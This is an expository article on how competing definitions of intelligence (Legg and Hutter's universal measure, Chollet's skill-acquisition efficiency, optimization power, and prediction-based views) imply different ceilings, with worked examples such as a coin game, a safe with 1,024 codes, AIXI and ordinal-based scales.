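# How competing definitions of intelligence imply different upper bounds

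## What does it mean for intelligence to have an upper bound?

An upper bound on intelligence, or ceiling, is a value that no person, animal or machine can exceed on a given measure of intelligence. Much of the interest in the idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine far better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether this process could continue without end depends partly on engineering and physics, and partly on how intelligence is measured, because some measures have a highest possible value and others do not.

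Writers disagree about what kind of quantity intelligence is. Many treat it like height, which can always be a little greater. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reviews models in which a single number, A, represents an AI system's capability, and A's growth depends on A itself. If the growth rate is proportional to A raised to a power above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he allows that A may have a conceptual or practical limit, but the equation itself includes neither.

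The AI researcher François Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than an "unbounded scalar stat, like height", in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Such a ratio can approach its optimum but cannot exceed it. In an earlier essay, Chollet called an intelligence explosion impossible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it comes from people measuring different things.

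### Four definitions

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many expert definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version adds up an agent's expected success over every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, that is, how much skill it gains on unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. On this view, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce it with enough training data.

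*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures an agent's optimization power by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it brought about. The smaller the fraction, the greater the optimization power, and a fraction of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. Yudkowsky does not equate this number with intelligence, which for him is optimization that is also efficient and works across many domains.

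The remaining definition ties intelligence to prediction and compression. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) describes it as the capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction and control, within limits on energy, time and memory. A table of random entries does not qualify, however large it is. Without the part about control, the definition becomes a measure of how well a system predicts data, or how briefly it can describe them.

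### Environments, priors and bits

A gambling game from Legg and Hutter introduces most of the vocabulary. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, here the coins and the person who tosses them and pays out. The environment receives the agent's actions (the guesses) and returns observations (how the coins fell) and rewards (a dollar or nothing). With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" averages 50 cents a round. No player can average more in the long run, so 50 cents is the ceiling of this environment.

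The player may not know that the coins are fair. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the possible environments before seeing any data. Suppose the player thinks it 90% likely that the coins are fair and 10% likely that both are trick coins with heads on both sides. The best opening guess is still "one", which wins with probability 45%, against about 33% for "two". If the first toss shows two heads, the probability of trick coins rises to about 31%, and the best guess switches to "two", which wins 48% of the time, against 35% for "one". A player with a different prior could reasonably keep guessing "one" after the same toss.

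A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. The suit of a card drawn from a shuffled deck carries two bits, one for its colour and one for which of the two suits of that colour it is.

Entropy extends this to sources whose outputs are not equally likely. It is the minimum average number of bits per output needed to encode a source whose probabilities are known. In the coin game, the result is one head half the time, no heads a quarter of the time and two heads a quarter of the time. If we write "one head" as 0, "no heads" as 10 and "two heads" as 11, a long record takes an average of 1.5 bits per result. This equals the entropy, so no other code can use fewer bits on average.

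Kolmogorov complexity measures a single string, rather than its source, by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros, which has a low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. An irregular string of the same length usually has no program much shorter than itself. Entropy, which measures the source, can be high when Kolmogorov complexity is low. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss even if it lands heads a thousand times in a row, but a very short program can print the string that records those heads. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is a problem for any measure that relies on it.

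### Four questions about a ceiling

"Intelligence has an upper bound" can answer several different questions, and people arguing about it often shift from one question to another.

A measure of intelligence may or may not have a ceiling. The coin game has one, but *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure with none. The paper counts a system as knowing a domain if a fixed, finite mechanism yields ever more independent outputs as the domain grows, and the system's "intelligence density" then goes to infinity. Arithmetic is one such domain, with the number of digits as its size. The schoolbook rules for addition seem to meet the condition, since the same few rules work for numbers of any length. So a system with quite modest ability can get an infinite score on this measure.

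Even an ideal agent may not be able to reach the upper bound. Suppose a player names a whole number n of 1 or more and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. The lowest upper bound on the reward is 1, but no player can reach it, because naming a larger number always earns a higher reward. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a theoretical agent called AIXI does reach the upper bound.

An upper bound on intelligence can exist in theory even if no real machine can reach it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compares worlds that consist only of tic-tac-toe or only of chess. Perfect tic-tac-toe is easy, and simple programs learn it by playing against themselves. Perfect chess also exists in theory: search every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. Hutter regards this as infeasible in practice, though he adds that the universe might contain enough matter to build an optimal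 chess player, but probably not an optimal Go player. AIXI is even further out of reach than perfect chess, since no program can implement it exactly, even with unlimited time and memory. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) rejects any notion of intelligence detached from physics, because every physical agent has finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to its surroundings. Under that approach, the best abstract algorithm is not a candidate for the upper bound.

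An upper bound on intelligence could still be far above human level. Good's argument requires machines to surpass humans by a wide margin, but not to become infinitely intelligent. Ord similarly argues that if capability levels off many orders of magnitude above where it started, a model of explosive growth could still describe most of the growth, even though it fails near the top. Hutter asks where humans stand on the Legg-Hutter scale. He doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but he cannot rule it out. Chollet's post claims both that a ceiling exists and that humans are close to it, but someone could accept the first claim and still think that machines could rise far above us.

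### Ranking systems and giving them numbers

All of this assumes some way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent. A ranking gives only their order. A numerical measure can also show that system A is ahead of B by twice as much as B is ahead of C, provided the differences between scores are meaningful.

IQ measures where a person stands among other people, because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100. On the usual American scale, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the "10,000 IQ" that Chollet mocks would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, and no group of humans could give that number a meaning. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure for machines largely for this reason.

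Agents' intelligence can also be compared without numbers. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats environments as voters in an election, where each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it and a mathematical rule combines the infinitely many votes into a verdict. One environment is not enough to judge intelligence, because for any agent in any deterministic environment, there is another agent that ignores everything it observes, takes the same actions and collects the same reward. The non-dictatorial versions of the rule, where no single environment decides every vote, rely on objects that mathematicians can prove to exist but cannot explicitly construct, so the method is more useful for reasoning about comparisons than for carrying them out.

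A ranking can have a top without numerical scores. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, for example, can't be outranked at the game, whatever score it is given. Scores can also be misleading about whether a ranking has a top. Suppose each system in an endless series is better than the one before. The same systems could be scored 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no upper bound, or 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with an upper bound of 1. Some comparisons don't even produce a ranking. Alexander notes that many practical methods for comparing agents can go in circles, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, in which case it makes no sense to ask which agent is at the top.

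### Speed and intelligence

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He imagines a virtual world with simulated people in it and speeds up the whole world uniformly. Measured by an outside clock, the inhabitants think faster, but they make the same decisions in the same order as before. They would notice the change only if they had a window onto the outside world, which would seem to slow down.

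Speed does matter when only the agent or only its environment runs faster. If only the agent runs faster, it has more time to think between observations, so its decisions should improve. Hutter suspects that this gain is limited too, since there may be only so much to conclude from a given amount of information. If only the environment runs faster, the agent sees more between actions but has less time to think about each observation.

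The awkward case is a pair of programs that respond identically to every possible input, one of them a thousand times faster. Is the faster one more intelligent? If it is, a chess program becomes more intelligent when its owner buys a new laptop, and the ceiling on intelligence depends on how fast computers can run. If it is not, two systems can be equally intelligent although one of them would beat the other at anything with a deadline. Neither answer is comfortable, and the definitions do not agree on one:

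- For Legg and Hutter an agent is just a rule that turns a history into the next action, and the environment waits its turn. The two programs are the same agent and get the same score.
- Chollet's formula has no term for time or computation, though he says that one could add them.
- Optimization power depends on the outcome, so speed makes a difference only where it changes what happens.
- *Intelligence as Useful Structure* includes finite time and energy in the definition itself, which leaves room to rank the faster program higher.

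Ord finds the same ambiguity in recent economic models of AI progress. In several of them, A stands for computational efficiency, or how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. When A rises sharply, these models produce what he calls an efficiency explosion, in which there are many more AI workers but they aren't necessarily more intelligent. He treats these models as something like a lower bound, because the AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent.

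Hutter thinks intelligence can't be speed alone, since humans are more intelligent than dogs and not merely faster. But speed would still matter at an upper bound, because systems that had all reached the optimum could differ in how fast they ran and in how much information they had.

### A safe with 1,024 codes

The four definitions are easier to compare on a single puzzle. A safe's code is equally likely to be any of 1,024 codes on a list the agent knows. The agent can first ask yes/no questions about the code, such as whether the last digit is even, and always gets a true answer. It then has one attempt to open the safe, earning a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The safe's owner decides how many questions to allow, from none to as many as the agent likes.

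Each definition measures something different in this example. Legg and Hutter would measure the agent's chance of opening the door, along with its chances of success in many other environments. Chollet would measure how much the agent had to know or be told before it could open the door, and whether it could cope with an unfamiliar lock. Yudkowsky would measure how small a target the agent hit when the door opened. The prediction view would measure how much probability the agent gave to the true code before it tried the dial, or how short a message it would need to write that code down.

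## Why is there a highest score for achieving goals across environments?

Legg and Hutter's measure has a highest possible score because of two choices they made in turning their definition into a formula. They capped the total reward that an agent can earn in any one environment at 1, and they gave the environments weights with a finite sum. An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

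where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns the history so far (all observations, rewards and actions) into probabilities for the next action. It may be a program, a person pressing buttons, or a rule that no program could follow.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. They can still involve chance: no program can predict a fair coin, but a very short one can state its probabilities.
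- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program, in bits).
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment over an unlimited number of steps.
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The weights have to be unequal because equal weights across infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the weights and the scores do too.

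The cap on reward excludes the coin game in its original form, because a player who can win a dollar every round can eventually collect more than any fixed sum. The usual remedy is discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts for 95% of the previous step's, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter put the limit on the environment instead, because whatever horizon a definition of intelligence sets, some task needs a longer one. In one of their examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" at each step of an endless game. It earns 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but only at steps where it switches, so its total reward cannot exceed 1.

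### Why the sum is finite

The weights add up to at most 1. Each environment's weight is the probability of producing its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 5-bit program comes up with probability 1/32, and one of length L with probability 2 to the minus L. The measure uses a type of computer on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so a single series of tosses can produce at most one program, and the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1. Since the agent earns between 0 and 1 in each environment, its score also lies between 0 and 1.

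Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, which add up to 13/32, so no agent can score above about 0.406. An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25, while one that masters only the most complex environment scores about 0.031. Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards in the past.

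### The agent at the top

The sum of the weights is a valid upper bound, but it may be higher than any agent can score. For example, two environments might have weights 1/4 and 1/8, with the first action determining the total reward. In the first environment, "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0, and in the second the rewards are reversed. An agent that was told which environment it was in before acting could earn 1 in both, for a total of 3/8, the sum of the weights. Without that information, it has to choose its first action the same way in both. Going left scores 1/4, going right scores 1/8, and tossing a fair coin scores 3/16, so the highest possible score is 1/4.

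In general, the highest score is the best that any single agent can achieve across all the environments without being told which one it is in. An agent's score is the reward it would expect if it were placed in an environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its weight and any leftover probability giving zero reward.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. At every step, it works out how probable each environment is, given the starting weights and everything that has happened so far. It then considers every possible future under each action and chooses the action with the highest expected reward from there on. AIXI scores highest by construction, because the score is the quantity it maximises. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI, so its top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent, which depends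 on whether the measure is a good one.

AIXI has the highest total score, but it is not the best agent in every environment. In the two-environment example it goes left, and an agent that always goes right beats it in the second environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty ten-dollar notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Answering "yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player who had learned nothing from the first twelve rounds might say "no" and survive. "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player could know.

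As in the number-naming game, a cap on total reward doesn't guarantee that a best agent exists. Suppose an agent can only wait or stop, and stopping at step n ends the game and gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 1/n. Waiting one more step always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no agent is best. Legg and Hutter assume a best agent exists when they write the upper bound as a maximum that AIXI reaches. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyses a version of the measure that guarantees one. This version restores discounting, which makes delayed rewards worth less, and allows only finitely many actions and observations.

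### The range of possible scores

Leike and Hutter show that all scores lie within a closed interval, one that includes its endpoints. AIXI has the highest score, and the lowest belongs to an agent they call AIXI's twin sister, which minimises expected reward instead of maximising it. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, since the minimiser has to work out how to earn rewards to avoid them. An agent that acts at random scores 1/2 if the prior is suitably symmetric.

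The lowest and highest possible scores both lie strictly between 0 and 1. One computable environment always gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so even the minimiser scores above 0. AIXI scores below 1 because another computable environment never gives any reward.

The scores do not always fill the interval. Leike and Hutter, who use deterministic agents, give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where one first action leads to full reward forever and the other leads to none. Every such agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Legg and Hutter also allow agents that randomise. An agent could toss a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to act like AIXI or its twin, and with the right weighting it could get any score in between.

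### Can a program reach the top?

AIXI needs the weights, which depend on the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, and no program can compute that. Proving that a program is the shortest for the job means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will finish. Legg and Hutter add that even without this problem, AIXI would be hopelessly impractical because it has to consider so many possible futures.

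Leike and Hutter conclude that no program gets exactly the highest or the lowest score. The exception is an agent with a fixed last step after which nothing counts, since a finite table could then list all of AIXI's moves. But programs can come as close as one likes. A program could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 90 makes up less than 1% of the total, so a 90-step table gets within 0.01 of the highest score.

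This result shows that near-perfect programs exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. The table needs about 10^27 entries even if the environment can give only two different responses at each step. And no general method can produce these tables for every k, because such a method would amount to a program for AIXI.

It also follows that there is no best program. Every program scores below AIXI, and there is always another program that scores closer to it. If machines are limited to what computers can do, their scores have an upper bound but no highest value, like the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

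In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a test that could be run on real programs. They generated environments as random programs in a language with very few instructions, and threw out any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps between consecutive moves by the agent. They also had to give up the cap on total reward, because there is no practical way to tell whether a random program will stay within it. Instead, they limited each reward to between −100 and +100 and fixed the number of rounds.

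The new score still has a maximum, which is lower than 100 per round. Each environment comes in two versions, one with all the rewards reversed. If an environment gives the same reward whatever the agent does, the rewards from its two versions cancel out for every agent, however intelligent.

### The safe with limited questions

An agent is limited by the information it has as well as by its computing power. An agent that can ask q questions about the safe, where q is at most ten, has at best a 2^q/1,024 chance of opening it.

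An agent can achieve this by asking each time whether the code is in the first half of the remaining list. After three questions, 128 codes remain, so its single attempt succeeds with probability 1/128, or 8/1,024. No agent can do better, because three yes/no questions have only eight possible sequences of answers, and a deterministic agent makes one particular attempt after each sequence. It can therefore open the safe for at most eight of the 1,024 codes. An agent that randomises can't do better either, because its success rate is an average over deterministic strategies.

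The ceiling is about 0.1% with no questions, 3% with five, 50% with nine and 100% with ten. More than ten questions don't help because the reward is already at its maximum. An infinitely fast computer has the same ceiling as a person working with a pencil. AIXI might do worse than the person at first, because it would have to learn from experience that it was dealing with a safe.

### What goes wrong without a cap on reward?

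If the coin game goes on forever at its original stakes, a player who always guesses "one" wins twice as much per round on average as a player who always guesses "two", but both can expect to win an infinite amount in total. Because the game has some positive weight in the overall sum, both players get an infinite score, and the measure no longer distinguishes between them.

A finite total reward in each environment doesn't guarantee a finite score if the totals have no common limit, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. For example, the nth environment in a series might give a reward of 2 to the power n for a correct first move. Describing the nth environment takes only slightly more than log₂ n extra bits, so the rewards grow much faster than the weights shrink. The sum is infinite for any agent with a fixed chance of making the correct move, however small. Negative rewards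 add another problem, since an infinite gain minus an infinite loss has no definite value.

Critics of the cap reasonably object that if the environment is the whole universe, it need not limit what an agent can earn. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation of what happens, and a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets events and applies the limit. I. J. Good's ever-improving machines could therefore reach the limit without running out of anything physical, because the limit comes from how the measure counts success.

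### Measures built to have no top

Simply removing the cap produces useless infinite scores, so a scale without a maximum needs a different design. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes one, and *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) restates it with a small correction. Two programs, a predictor and an evader, play a game in which they simultaneously choose 0 or 1 each round. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor "learns" an evader if, after some finite number of rounds, it matches the evader's digit in every later round.

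Hibbard sorts the evaders into levels by limits on how long they take to compute their moves. The limits come from a standard list of the primitive recursive functions, roughly the functions a program can compute with loops whose number of repetitions it sets in advance. Level m uses the first m functions on the list, so the limits never get tighter as m increases. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns every evader.

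Every level has a predictor that can reach it. In round n, this predictor runs the first n possible programs under the level's time limit and copies the first one that would have made the same moves as the evader so far. Each wrong candidate causes at most one mistake, and only finitely many candidates come before the evader's own program, so the mistakes eventually stop.

The finite scores therefore have no upper bound, but the scale has a highest score, which is infinity. A predictor gets this score if it learns every evader at every level, and by the same argument, a program can do this. The Ackermann function is computable and eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so a predictor that uses it as a time limit learns all the evaders in Hibbard's hierarchy, and even a better predictor can only match its score.

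Using a list of all computable functions would fix this. For any predictor, some evader runs a copy of the predictor and plays the opposite digit. Some level would now include that evader, so no program could score infinity, though every finite level would still be reachable. Alexander and Hibbard mention this variant but don't develop it. They conjecture that its scores would be even harder to compute than Hibbard's, which no program can compute in general.

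A predictor with a higher level in this game isn't necessarily better against every evader. Alexander and Hibbard write that any predictor can be improved so that it learns all the same evaders and at least one more. That works if the evaders ignore their opponent's moves, but it seems to fail if they react. An evader could let the old predictor learn it but evade the new one as soon as the two predictors' moves differ. The game is also a narrow test. Alexander and Hibbard suggest ordering a general AI to play it and using the result as an approximate measure of its intelligence, but they accept that an AI could be poor at this game and very good at other things.

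### Counting past infinity

Hibbard's levels are whole numbers, but Alexander and Hibbard argue that even the real numbers are too few to measure how fast functions grow. Suppose faster-growing functions always got higher numbers, and the numbers had no upper limit. Then there would be a function with a number above 1, another with a number above 2, and so on. A function whose value at n is one more than the sum of the first n functions' values at n eventually outgrows all of them. Its number would have to be higher than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

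Ordinals don't have this problem. They continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Alexander and Hibbard attach a function to each ordinal and use the functions as time limits for the evaders. On one of their scales, ω stands for the function n, ω² for n squared and ω^ω for n to the power n. Another scale uses functions that grow far faster, so it can separate stronger predictors but makes coarser distinctions among weaker ones. Both scales stop at ε₀ and give a grade of infinity to anything beyond it. They can be extended, but it becomes less and less clear how to choose the functions.

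Ordinals also allow comparisons that ordinary scores rule out. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but still less intelligent than the master. If each improvement is worth at least one point, the master can't have a finite score, but it could have a score of ω.

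Alexander's own measure is based on what an agent knows, not on how well it achieves goals. He imagines the agent alone in an empty room, listing theorems forever. The agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. A notation is a program that prints only other notations, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals they stand for. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, a program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

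No agent that a computer could simulate has the highest score. A program can list all the notations that such an agent knows, and that program is itself a notation for an ordinal greater than all those on the list. Another agent could know this notation in addition to the listed ones. No program can list every notation because, as *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) points out, that program would have to stand for an ordinal greater than itself.

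Even this scale has an upper bound, the first ordinal that has no notation of this kind. The scores of simulable agents rise towards this bound but never reach it, much as the scores of programs do on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Alexander also uses his measure to argue against an intelligence explosion. A designer that knows its machine's program, and knows that everything the machine concludes is true, can work out a notation for an ordinal larger than any the machine knows, so the designer must score higher. He allows one exception, in which two designers each write half of the program and keep their half secret from the other.

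The argument depends heavily on giving the designer unlimited time, which lets it run its own machine and adopt every theorem the machine proves. The designer therefore never falls behind. A machine that proved in an hour what its designer would need a thousand years to prove would still rank below its designer on this measure.

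## Is efficiency at acquiring new skills bounded?

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. This efficiency should have a limit, because a learner can't use information it doesn't have. Chollet's formula does have an upper bound in many cases, but some learners can avoid it, and its value depends partly on choices the evaluator makes.

### Buying skill

Chollet discounts skill because a developer can give it to a system, either by supplying so much training data that the system rarely encounters anything new or by building in the solution. For example, a program can play perfect tic-tac-toe from a table of moves that a programmer typed in. A child who works out the same moves after a dozen games plays no better, but she did the learning herself. Someone would have to give them both a new game to tell them apart.

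*Intelligence as Useful Structure* shows the same thing with a toy calculation. An agent sees two bits, of which one determines the safe action and the other is noise. One learner stores the rule, and another stores a table of all four cases. Both are always right in training. Across 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant bits, the rule learner succeeds in all of them and the table learner in 54%.

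The tasks must also be new to the developer, who could otherwise build in the answers. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzles of the kind Chollet proposed, still uses his definition. It counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the system learns as efficiently as humans.

### Chollet's formula

In slightly simplified notation, a learner's intelligence is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\,\right]$$

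where:

- $T$ is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks over which the evaluator takes the average.
- $\theta_T$ is the skill threshold, the score that counts as success on the task.
- $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on skill at the task. It also puts scores from different tasks on a common scale.
- $C$ is a curriculum, a series of training experiences that brings the learner up to the threshold, and $p_C$ is its probability. Curricula that fail to do this add nothing.
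- $GD$ is the generalization difficulty, $P$ the learner's priors and $E$ its experience.

The last three are relative to $S$, the shortest program that performs the task at the threshold. The length of $S$ is $K(S)$.

Generalization difficulty is the fraction of $S$ that is still missing once we have the learner's initial state and the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) glosses it more simply as the information that a task requires beyond the training data. It is near 0 if the training solution also works in the evaluation, and near 1 if the evaluation calls for something quite different. (Chollet's wording describes the fraction "explained", but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained.)

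"Priors" here means built-in knowledge, not the probabilities of the earlier sections. $P$ is the fraction of $S$ that the learner's initial state supplies. $E$ is the sum, over training, of the information about $S$ that each new piece of data contains and the learner's current state lacks. Data that are irrelevant or already known to the learner add nothing to $E$.

The safe can illustrate these terms if we give it a much longer code, a random string of 1,000 bits, so that the code makes up nearly all of the shortest solution. In training, the learner asks for one bit of the code at a time. In the evaluation, it makes a single attempt to open the door. Asking questions earns no reward, so the shortest program that does as well as possible in training contains nothing about the code. Four learners might get these results:

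| Bits known at the start | Answers the learner remembers | GD | P | E | GD/(P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | all | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 300 | half | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.01 |

The third learner needs about 1,400 questions to pick up 700 missing bits, and the fourth needs about 70,000. All four open the safe, but their scores differ because of what they knew beforehand and how much they forgot.

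### Does the formula have a ceiling?

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that Chollet proves no theorems about his formula, so we have to work out from the definitions whether it has an upper bound. Generalization difficulty lies between 0 and 1, so its ratio to priors plus experience can be large only if that sum is small.

Let $s_0$ be the learner's state before training, $s_n$ its state after the last step, and $d_t$ the data it receives in state $s_t$. Write $K(S \mid x)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $S$ given $x$ as input.

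1. The priors are $[K(S) - K(S \mid s_0)]/K(S)$.
2. The experience at step $t$ is $[K(S \mid s_t) - K(S \mid s_t, d_t)]/K(S)$.
3. The learner computes its next state from its current state and the new data, so the next state can't contain more information about $S$ than those two contained together. The experience at step $t$ is therefore at least $[K(S \mid s_t) - K(S \mid s_{t+1})]/K(S)$.
4. When we add up all the steps, the intermediate states cancel, and total experience is at least $[K(S \mid s_0) - K(S \mid s_n)]/K(S)$.
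5. When we add the priors, the initial state cancels too, which leaves

$$P + E \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{K(S \mid s_n)}{K(S)}$$

If the trained learner's state determines the shortest solution, $K(S \mid s_n)$ is close to 0. Priors plus experience then come to about 1 or more, so the ratio can't be much above 1. This holds only up to an additive constant for each step of training.

There is also a tighter limit, because generalization difficulty is what remains after accounting for the initial state and so can't exceed $1 - P$. A learner that starts with 30% of the solution can't have a ratio above about 0.7, as in the second row of the table, and only a learner that starts with no relevant knowledge can reach 1. Gurevich cites research on "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire soon after, including ways of representing objects, actions, number and space. On any task that draws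 on this knowledge, a person's maximum ratio is below 1.

A learner at the ceiling keeps every relevant bit it receives. This fits the "optimality bound" in the later Chollet post that Towell quotes, since a learner that wastes no information cannot improve further.

### Learners that escape the ceiling

The derivation assumes that the shortest solution can be recovered from the trained learner's state. Chollet notes that a learner may produce a different solution, and that solution may contain little information about the shortest one.

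Suppose the safe also opens with a master code, an unrelated string of 1,500 bits. The shortest solution still uses the 1,000-bit code. A learner that is told the master code can open the door without receiving any information about the shorter code. Its priors and experience are therefore both 0, and the formula divides 1 by 0. If the learner also picked up one bit of the shorter code, its ratio would be 1/0.001, or 1,000, although it did nothing clever in either case.

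So the formula as written has no strict ceiling. We could restore one by measuring all three terms against the learner's own solution, because the learner's final state always determines that solution. But a task's generalization difficulty would then depend on how each learner solved it.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. A large neural network almost certainly doesn't contain the shortest solution to anything. But two programs that both recognise cats probably share a lot of information, so few real learners would have priors and experience near 0. A learner could also exceed the ceiling by luck. It might open the safe by picking a code at random, without having received any information about it, though with a 1,000-bit code the chance is negligible.

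### Gurevich's critique

The additive constants are a more serious problem. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the score depends on the programming language, and a change of language can alter every length by a fixed amount. Gurevich gives an example in which the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, so generalization difficulty is 1/100. In a language where every length is a million bits greater, the same fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. (A language would have this property if every program had to begin with the same million-bit header.)

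The choice of language also changes the ceiling. If priors plus experience come to 1 in the first language, the ratio is 0.01. Priors and experience are each a difference between two lengths, divided by the length of the solution. The header cancels in the differences but not in the divisor, so in the second language priors plus experience come to 100/1,000,100, or about 0.0001. The ratio is now about 10,000, although the learner has done the same things. A ceiling near 1 therefore makes sense only in a language whose fixed overheads are short compared with the solutions.

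Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with very little built in, but he shows that no program can estimate all these lengths, even to within a fixed error. He concludes that the mathematics can inspire Chollet's approach but isn't really its foundation. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes a similar complaint about both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's, calling them "highly subjective" because the result depends on the machine that interprets the program.

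None of this refutes the idea behind the formula. Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, though he doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. He also presented Chollet's definition to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who asked what real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

### What the evaluator decides

Chollet's measure is an average, so a wider scope doesn't by itself raise a score. A learner with a ratio of 0.4 on every task scores the same over ten tasks as over a thousand, if all the tasks have equal value. Adding a task that it can't master lowers its score. A specialist with a ratio of 0.6 at a single board game can therefore outscore a generalist with 0.4 at everything, unless both are scored over the same scope. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, is a sum of rewards that are never negative, so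 success in one more environment always raises the score.

The evaluator also chooses the values and the thresholds. If value times threshold equals 1 for every task, the ceiling derived above is about 1. If the evaluator doubles all the values, the ceiling doubles even though no learner has changed.

Changing only some of the values can reverse a ranking. Suppose learner A has ratios of 0.6 and 0.2 on two tasks, and learner B has 0.3 and 0.4. If both tasks have a value of 1, A leads by 0.40 to 0.35. If the second task's value is raised to 2, B leads by 0.55 to 0.50.

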